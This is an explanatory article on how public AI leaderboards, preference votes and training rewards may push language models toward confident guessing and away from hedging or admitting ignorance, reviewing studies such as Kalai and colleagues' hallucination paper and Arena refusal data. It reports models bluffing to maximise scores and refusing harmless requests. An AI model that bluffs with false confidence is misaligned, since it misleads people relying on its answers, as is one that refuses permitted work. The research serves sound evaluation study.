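# Public leaderboards and the confidence, hedging and humility of AI models

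## What leaderboards measure and what confidence, hedging and humility mean

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on a test or by people's votes. Most of the ranked systems are large language models, which produce text piece by piece and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies compete for the top places, so a ranking that began as a measurement can become a goal. For instance, if a test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that never admits it. Leaderboards could similarly influence how sure a model sounds and which requests it turns down. Researchers disagree about how much this happens.

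### Three kinds of leaderboard

The simplest kind of leaderboard uses a test with fixed answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to the tendons of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium made the test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they admitted a question only if the leading models of the day failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which expert reviewers then cut down. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. A second language model compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the first models tested, got 2.7% right. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had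 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). The two sets are not directly comparable.

Arena ranks models by votes and has no answer key. By its own account, it began as a research project at UC Berkeley; it was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before taking its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before seeing the models' names. Votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026).

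Those points come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess. Each model gets a rating, and the difference *d* between the ratings of models A and B predicts how often voters will prefer A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues note in *Chatbot Arena* that the calculation is a logistic regression. It gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of the votes between them. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the runner-up means about 51%.

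The fit can also include terms for things that sway voters without making an answer better. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the rankings, has an extension that adjusts for style. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes that it collects in the middle of ordinary chats. It had noticed that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

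A composite index averages several tests into one number. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. It launched on 27 October 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 58 points. Whoever chooses the weights decides how much admitting ignorance affects a model's score. Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the index to HLE-Diamond. The HLE prompt includes a request for the model's confidence in its answer, but only the answer's correctness counts toward the index.

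Another 15% goes to AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. Two-thirds of that share depends on accuracy. The remaining third, 5% of the whole index, depends on the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The test's headline figure, the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, or 50 in this example. Within the general category, only the score for hallucination, worth 5% of the index, rises when a model replaces a wrong answer with "I don't know".

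### How a company builds a model, and where a score can select

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company Z.ai pretrained its model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. A pretrained model continues any text plausibly, but not necessarily truthfully. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. The model has learned what a date looks like, so it may well supply one anyway.

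The developer then trains the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The human comparisons are similar to those on Arena. In both cases, a person picks the better of two answers but may not know which one is true.

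A further stage uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a version of this for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, whose training compared groups of outputs against predefined rules. This stage resembles HLE, since an attempt either passes or fails. Companies mix and repeat these stages, so the order is only a rough guide.

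A leaderboard score can determine which training method, model version or product survives at four points. The most direct is the training target, where the developer trains the model to do well on the leaderboard or something very like it. In April 2025 LMArena complained that Meta had not made clear that the Llama 4 model it entered was a version customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

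Scores have a less visible effect on the choice of method. If a technique makes a model say "I don't know" more often but lowers its accuracy on the usual tests by two points, the team may well abandon it, even though nobody wanted a model that bluffs. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms in this way throughout development.

Companies next choose which version to release. They put unfinished models on Arena under codenames, and Arena tells its voters that their feedback can influence which ones go forward. After release, leaderboards also influence which products users choose. Arena recommends cheaper models as well as the top one, such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro at a tenth of the price. The influence on users may be weakening. Stanford HAI found the best models of four companies within 25 points of one another on Arena in March 2026, and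 suggested that cost and reliability may play a greater part in what people adopt. By the formula above, a 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

Only one of the four, a training target, changes a model's parameters directly. The other three select among methods or models that already exist. Selection can still shift behaviour considerably when repeated over many generations of models.

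### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks a model what year German chemists discovered the nerve agent sarin. The accepted answer is 1938. The table shows four possible replies, plus a wrong answer for comparison, and the credit each would earn under two kinds of scoring. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Net scoring, as on AA-Omniscience, also subtracts a point for an error.

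| Behaviour | Reply | Binary grading | Net scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | "They discovered it in 1938." | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged answer | "Probably 1938, though I am not certain of the year." | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | "I don't know which year it was." | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about chemical weapons." | 0 | 0 |
| Confident error | "They discovered it in 1944." | 0 | −1 |

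Hedging means giving an answer with words that mark it as uncertain. It doesn't affect the score under either rule, because the grader looks only for the year, but it would matter a lot to a person deciding how far to trust the reply.

Abstention and refusal earn the same credit and are easy to confuse. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know, and refuses when it declines on grounds of policy or ethics, whether or not it could have answered. Usage varies, and Artificial Analysis writes of "refusing to answer" when the model plainly lacks the knowledge. Teaching a model the history it lacks would remove its need to abstain on a history question, but would not change a refusal made on policy or ethical grounds.

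Humility in a model's behaviour means acting on the limits of its knowledge. A humble model hedges, abstains or asks for more information when it is unsure, and answers plainly when it is sure. By this standard, a model that adds "I may be wrong" when naming the capital of France is no humbler than one that bluffs. A humble model can still guess. Kalai and colleagues count a model as reliable if it guesses when the instructions call for a best guess and abstains when they do not, much as students guess more freely in an exam than in conversation.

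### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is correct. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 50% confidence, about fifty of them will be right. To measure calibration, HLE prompts each model to state its confidence, from 0% to 100%, with every answer.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and 0 is perfect. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its calibration error is 90 − 60, or 30 percentage points. Ten answers is a small sample, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true 90% chance of being right on each answer would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty tries.

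When answers come with several levels of confidence, one groups them by level, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and seven are right, the second gap is 10 points and the average over all twenty answers is 20. This average does not show that the model was too sure in one group and not sure enough in the other. HLE uses a variant, the root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. Squaring makes large gaps count for more, so the same twenty answers give about 22 points. Figures from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

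Even when a model has a low calibration error, its stated confidence may not show which answers to doubt. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence for every one has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The confidence a model states on request also may not match the tone of its ordinary prose. The same model could state 60% confidence when the prompt asks for a figure and write "They discovered it in 1938" when it does not.

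### From a single output to a disposition

A single bluff does not show that a model tends to bluff. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can guess at a question on one run and decline to answer it on the next. A disposition is a tendency that holds across tasks and wordings. To show that a model is disposed to guess when unsure, a researcher would have to ask it many questions it cannot answer, in different subjects and phrasings, several times each, and find a high rate of guessing throughout.

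A single attempt can hide how inconsistently a model performs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models easy tasks in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right at the first attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter count that required consistent success across a family. Confidence should be checked in a similar way, though a model might guess only when a question looks like part of a test. That pattern would also be stable, but it would be narrower than a general habit of guessing and would matter much less to someone asking about a medicine at home.

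### Three views

The first explanation for why models bluff, which might be called the guessing view, is that tests with fixed answers reward guessing. Binary grading gives a point for a correct guess and takes none away for a wrong one, so models that guess rank higher on leaderboards, and developers who select by score end up choosing them. Kalai and colleagues hold this view, and they doubt that adding a few honesty tests can help while the main tests give no credit for "I don't know".

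According to the voting view, Arena and preference training lead models to sound confident. People who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it sounds, and a firm answer sounds better than a doubtful one. If so, models learn an assured tone even on questions that have no answer key.

On the other-causes view, leaderboards have less influence on how models behave. Pretraining produces confident errors before anyone scores the model, and Kalai and colleagues themselves provide some of the best support for this point. Companies also set their own policies on what a model should refuse. Leaderboards might therefore mostly record behaviour that has other causes.

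The three views can each be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. Unlike the other-causes view, the guessing and voting views depend on companies training models for leaderboards or choosing releases by them. If competition makes models overconfident, newer models should be no better calibrated than older ones, or worse, and should abstain less often. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a company's policy could make them more or less frequent whatever the rankings reward. The views also differ on what should happen when the instructions change. A model that guesses because it treats a question as part of an exam should stop when told that errors lose points, while an ingrained habit should persist. The views disagree most about the remedy. If scoring is the main cause, a leaderboard that penalises errors should eventually lead to models that abstain more. If it is not,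 changing the score should have little effect.

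## The view that accuracy scores favour models that guess

Under binary grading, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models bluff. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, worked at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala is at Georgia Tech. They liken a language model to a student in a hard exam who writes an answer to every question. Outside school, people learn the value of admitting doubt, but on this account models rarely do, because developers judge them mostly by exams.

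### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Take a single question. The model knows that "I don't know" earns nothing, but it may have no idea of the answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that it should answer anyway if it wants the highest expected score:

1. The grader accepts at least one possible answer. Every form of "I don't know" gets 0, so the accepted answer must be a real attempt.
2. The model can attach a probability to each possible answer. These probabilities add up to at least 1, because one of the answers is certain to earn the point.
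3. The number of possible answers is finite. If each had a probability of zero, the sum would be zero, so at least one answer has a probability *p* above zero.
4. Giving that answer earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining is therefore always the worse choice.

A stranger's birthday could fall on any of 365 dates, ignoring leap years, so the most likely date has at least a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call the proof trivial in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper. They point out that the proof also applies to models that can search the web, since a search may find nothing useful. It does not apply to questions whose answer key accepts "can't tell". One such question, from the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

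The preprint describes two models that differ only in that one expresses uncertainty and the other always guesses. Suppose each can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. The careful model scores 60 and makes no errors. The guessing model gets four more right on average, for a score of 64 with 36 errors. It can never score below the careful model, and it ties only if all 40 guesses are wrong, which would happen about once in 68 tests. Net scoring, which subtracts errors from correct answers, would put the careful model ahead by 60 to 28.

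The proof shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how large it is. On a thousand unknown birthdays, blind guessing would gain about three points, too few to notice among the other differences between two models. Guessing gains more on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess is worth a quarter of a point on MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question. At that rate, the guesser in the example would score 70 instead of 64. The incentive is strongest when a model can narrow down the options and weakest when it knows nothing.

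### Two OpenAI models on one test

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on it, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, without telling the models how their answers would be scored.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy by 4.6 points, or about 200 questions. But it also gave roughly 2,400 more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini, which is twelve extra errors for each extra correct answer. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. The net scores are −4.8 for GPT-5-mini and −56.2 for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, gives somewhat different accuracy figures from an earlier run, 24% for o4-mini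 and 22% for GPT-5-mini, but the ranking is the same.

Guessing probably produced the lead, since GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead when both models were told to make their best guess. The table alone cannot show this, because the models differ in more than their willingness to guess. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores of 20.6% and 16.0% could not tell that one model was wrong on three questions in four and the other on one in five.

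### Ten evaluations from four leaderboards

The incentive would not matter much if only a few tests worked like this, so Kalai and colleagues looked at how four popular leaderboards treat "I don't know". Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, combine tests that other people made. The other two, SWE-bench and HLE, are single tests with their own leaderboards. HELM used five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard used six, with three in common, so the four leaderboards covered ten different tests.

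| Test | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions, multiple choice | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many subjects, multiple choice | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Writing that must follow exact instructions | HELM and Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chatbot users | HELM | Partial |
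| BBH | 23 tasks from the larger BIG-bench collection | Open LLM | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning, multiple choice | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | Its own | None |
| HLE | Expert-level questions | Its own | None |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour guessing over abstaining. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which would describe most abstentions, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

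Kalai and colleagues chose the ten tests for their prominence rather than at random. As evidence that the tests matter, they cite the results that Google and OpenAI publish for their own models, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported six of the ten. They looked at the leaderboards in June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. They left out Arena and other rankings based on votes. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and some allow for "I don't know", including the bias test with the bombing question. The "nine out of ten" figure is therefore a fair description of the best-known accuracy tests of mid-2025 but a poor estimate for AI testing in general.

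Tests of AI agents, which do tasks such as booking something on a website, have a similar gap. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers an agent whose instructions leave out a detail it needs. The agent can stop to ask, which uses up turns, or guess and perhaps finish the task. WebArena, one of the standard tests, compares the final state of the website with the expected one, so an agent that spends its turns on checking can reach the step limit and score zero. *Designing for Doubt* also describes work by Kapoor and colleagues, who noticed that graders of web agents give zero points both for leaking a user's card details and for abstaining.

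### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain the origin of false answers with a separate result about pretraining, since accuracy scores cannot account for it. They argue that a pretrained model would give false answers about facts that appear only once in its training text, even if that text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

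The reasoning uses an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a large sample appear only once, there must be many more that the sample missed, and the share of single appearances estimates how often the next item will be new. A model that imitates text full of birthdays will state a date for the missing ones too, and for each person 364 dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove in a supplement that, with at least 99% probability,

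error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20%, *m* is 364 (the number of wrong dates) and *N* is one billion, the bound is about 19% minus *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's output departs from the training text, by comparing how often each contains statements to which the model assigns a high probability. This kind of calibration concerns how often a model produces certain texts, not the confidence it states when asked. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large. Later training can therefore remove the errors by moving the model away from imitating the training text.

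In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the result in simulations and found that false answers rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. In some cases they also halved the errors by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which deliberately miscalibrated the model. Both findings fit the theorem. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the architecture of language models is to blame. Kalai and colleagues argue that models start to bluff because of pretraining and continue because of how they are scored.

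### Why a separate honesty test may not be enough

Several tests already penalise false answers, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding such tests can remedy bluffing while the main scores stay as they are. Their preprint compares bluffing with a more trivial fault, the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". A single test can correct that habit, because a model that drops the word does no worse on any other test. But a model that learns to abstain to do well on an honesty test loses points on every accuracy test where a guess might have been right.

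Suppose an index averages ten tests of 100 questions, and the two models from the earlier example perform on each test as before. If nine tests count accuracy and the tenth uses net scoring, the guesser averages 60.4 and the careful model 60, so the guesser still ranks higher. If two tests use net scoring, the guesser drops to 56.8 and the careful model takes the lead. The two models tie when one test in nine uses net scoring.

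So the pessimism depends on how much weight each test gets, and on how much a lucky guess is worth compared with the penalty for an error. A few strict tests could outweigh many lenient ones if the rankings people read gave them enough weight. Kalai and colleagues expect that this won't happen, and they cite the 2025 AI Index, which reported that hallucination tests had not caught on widely among AI researchers. They would rather change the main tests so that each question includes the penalty for an error.

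HLE's calibration error does not change the incentive either, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not measure hallucination. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and still have a perfect calibration error of zero.

### From a higher score to a model that guesses

The proof concerns a test-taker that tries to score as many points as possible. It does not show that training turns a language model into such a test-taker, or that a company would choose to release one. Ravikumar distinguishes three things that are easily confused: the reward a model gets during training, the use of benchmark scores to choose which models to release, and a company's product decisions. Researchers have good experimental evidence only on the training reward.

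*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training method that compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under a binary reward, training makes the two right answers more likely and the other six less likely, without distinguishing errors from abstentions. If none of the eight is right, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Training with this reward can therefore make abstaining less likely, but never more likely.

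Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in this way and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Before training, it got 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong, and abstained on the rest. After training with a binary reward, it got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, and never abstained. After training with net scoring as the reward, it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

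In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles with almost identical settings but different point penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the guessing, at least in a model of this size.

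The effect also extends to questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems with a necessary fact missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. Ordinary training cut such replies by more than 80% in some cases. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 75% of the unanswerable test problems, up from none. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 83% to 79%.

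A binary reward can make a model more accurate. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used one to train the same Llama model on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Abstention fell from 6% to zero, but accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, so errors also fell. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, abstention fell from 32.5% to zero and errors rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. When Gao and colleagues penalised errors instead, Llama's accuracy was only 34.9%, and in some runs a model ended up abstaining on every question. A developer who wanted a knowledgeable model might therefore choose the binary reward even if no leaderboard existed.

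Rewarding only accuracy can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a binary reward on questions about supplied passages. Its average calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six unfamiliar tests but fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the kind of question it had trained on, so the harm came from how the training carried over to new tasks. A reward that also scored the model's stated confidence reduced the error on the unfamiliar tests to 0.21, with almost no loss of accuracy.

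All of these experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and most used one kind of reward at a time, while companies mix many kinds. More importantly, the experiments tested the effects of training rewards rather than leaderboards. As Ravikumar observes, a benchmark affects training directly only where it is also used as training data. Otherwise it can affect training only if it influences the people who choose methods and releases.

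The *Nature* paper offers little evidence about those choices. Kalai and colleagues write that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", but they document no case in which a company dropped a more careful model because of its accuracy. Their nearest evidence is an experiment in which a simple check for inconsistent answers reduced both errors and accuracy in four leading models. This shows an obstacle to adopting the check, but not that anyone rejected it. In its summary, OpenAI makes the more cautious claim that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but do motivate developers to build models that guess.

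Some of the paper's own material points the other way. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. *TruthRL* came mostly from researchers at Meta, so at least one large company has studied how to train against guessing. Ravikumar, who accepts most of the argument about incentives, also thinks that honesty training has narrowed the gap in the models people use. Companies can clearly resist the incentive to maximise accuracy scores, but it could still matter when a team has to decide whether a few points of accuracy are worth giving up.

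Binary grading ignores hedges, so a model that guessed at every question would lose no points on these tests by labelling each guess as a guess. Accuracy scores can help explain why models answer when they should abstain, but they do much less to explain why the answers sound so sure.

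## The view that preference votes favour answers that sound sure

Arena's voters, unlike an answer key, can respond to the tone of a reply. Their votes can make models sound sure only if people prefer firm answers to hedged ones, reward models learn that preference, and training passes it on to language models. The evidence is stronger for the first two steps than for the last.

### Votes on replies that decline to answer

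Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how Arena voters react when a model declines a request. Of 57,477 comparisons, Pasch kept the 49,938 with one prompt and two replies, so that later turns could not affect the vote. Pasch then labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted all the replies into five types. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

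A model "declines for lack of ability or information" when it replies, for example, that it has no access to today's gold price. This type includes abstentions but is broader. A disclaimer is a warning attached to a real attempt at the task, such as "I cannot predict the line-up for sure, but based on past matches…".

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
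| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a disclaimer about the model's limits | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Declines for lack of ability or information | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refuses on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the opposing reply was an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, and replies that declined for lack of ability or information won 13%. Weak models may refuse more often, and refusals are usually short, so Pasch adjusted for the model, the length of the replies and the type of the opposing reply. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and the other kind of refusal lowered it by 21.

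If a tie counts as half a win, ordinary answers score 51.5% and replies that decline for lack of ability or information score 35.5%. By a rough calculation, a model that switched from answering to declining on one prompt in ten would lose 1.6 percentage points overall, or about 11 rating points. That is a small loss, but larger than the 7-point gap between the top two models on Arena in November 2026.

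Voters were less harsh when a refusal seemed justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as sensitive, and 7% when it did not. They won 15% of the time for requests about illegal activity and 17% for hateful ones, but only 5% for sexual or violent content. About 70% of the refused prompts were not flagged, and many of these were harmless requests, such as jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Part of the penalty therefore fell on refusals that had little justification.

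Longer ethical refusals also did better, with each standard deviation of extra length raising the chance of winning by 9 points. Wording closer to the user's request added 1.6 points. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people likewise preferred refusals that gave reasons and offered alternatives. Extra length made no clear difference when the model declined because it lacked the ability or information.

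The votes are old and probably come from a set that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running Arena, released in May 2024. That set covers models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and people may react differently to the refusals of current models.

An abstention also loses because it contains no answer, regardless of its tone. Hedged answers are a fairer test of whether voters prefer certainty. Disclaimers about the model's limits are the closest thing to hedging in Pasch's data, and they lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points after the adjustments. But many of these disclaimers are stock phrases about being an AI, and they reveal little about how sure the model is of a particular fact.

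### Votes on confident and hedged answers

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured tone more directly, using 10,000 English conversations held on Arena between June and August 2024. For each pair of replies, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one that showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. The researchers then compared these picks with the voters' choices. Their "strength" score multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the two replies. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

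Making more confident statements scored +0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. The highest scores were +0.17 for structured formatting and +0.16 for length. These scores look small partly because the two replies in many pairs do not differ in a given trait. One reply was more confident in 43% of the pairs, and voters who picked a winner in those pairs chose the more confident reply about 61% of the time. When one reply admitted more uncertainty, they chose it about 41% of the time.

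Factual correctness scored +0.11, which suggests that voters reward more than tone. But Gemini was a poor judge of correctness. In a check on 100 comparisons, it agreed with one of the researchers 61% of the time on which reply was more correct and 80% of the time on which was more confident. Random guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other collections of human judgements. Confidence scored +0.06 in MultiPref, whose annotators include experts, and +0.10 in PRISM, which concentrates on controversial topics. Admitting uncertainty scored +0.01 in MultiPref and −0.01 in PRISM. All three groups leaned towards confidence, but only Arena's voters clearly marked models down for admitting uncertainty.

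All of these are correlations, and a confident reply may be better in other ways. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone deliberately by giving five language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. One group of paid raters scored the answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample for errors themselves.

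The cautious answers received the lowest scores. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although Hosking and colleagues' own check found fewer. The experiment did not fully isolate tone, because the cautious instruction also made answers shorter and raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared errors.

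A cleaner test changes only the opening words of an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries, showed them the start of a model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…" or "I think it's…", and had them choose between relying on the model and looking up the answer. They relied on the model about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or opened plainly with "The answer is…", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extended this work to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and found overreliance in each language it tested.

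Trusting an answer is different from preferring it, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. But expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with added certainty.

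The raters disliked doubt but did not favour added certainty. This is a problem for a simple version of the voting view, in which "I'm certain it's 1938" should beat "It's 1938". Both findings make sense if people already hear a plain statement as confident, as the participants in the experiment did. This may also explain Findeis and colleagues' result, since a judge asked for the more confident of two replies would presumably pick a plain one over a hedged one. On this reading, voters favour answers without hedges but do not especially like added claims of certainty.

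### Arena's corrections for style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's correction for style in August 2024, when many people wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. In effect, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*d* + *s*)/400))

Here *d* is A's lead in rating once style is accounted for, and *s* is the number of points that A gains from its style, which covers length, headings, bold type and lists. Both are estimated from the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only *d*. Suppose A wins 57% of its votes against B, a lead of 50 points. If 30 of those points come from A's longer and more elaborately formatted replies, its corrected lead *d* is 20 points, and it would win only 53% of the votes if both models wrote in the same style. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini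 down the ranking and Claude up.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and to sentiment, scored from very negative to very positive. Sentiment differs from confidence, because "They discovered it in 1938" and "Probably 1938, though I am not certain of the year" are both roughly neutral. Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard based on votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists corrections for length, formatting and loading time. None of these covers confidence or hedging, though the length correction may remove a little of the effect if confident replies also tend to be longer.

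Adding a term for confidence would take away some of the credit that a more knowledgeable model deserves, because such a model has good reason to sound surer. A fair correction would have to distinguish justified confidence from bluffing, and Arena would need to know the right answers to do that. A correction would also change only the ranking, not the votes, so a company that trains a reward model on the raw votes would still train it on the voters' taste for bold type and firm statements.

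### From votes to reward models

In May 2024 LMSYS offered $100,000 in prizes for programs that could predict such votes, and suggested the data as a testbed for reward models. In October, Arena wrote that most language models are optimised with a reward model or an AI judge that approximates human preference. A bias in reward models could therefore affect many products.

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies about capital cities. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to replies that stressed their certainty and −1.86 to replies that expressed doubt. The raters' preferences had followed the same order.

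Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers. In their view, a reward model capable of the task should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

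All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

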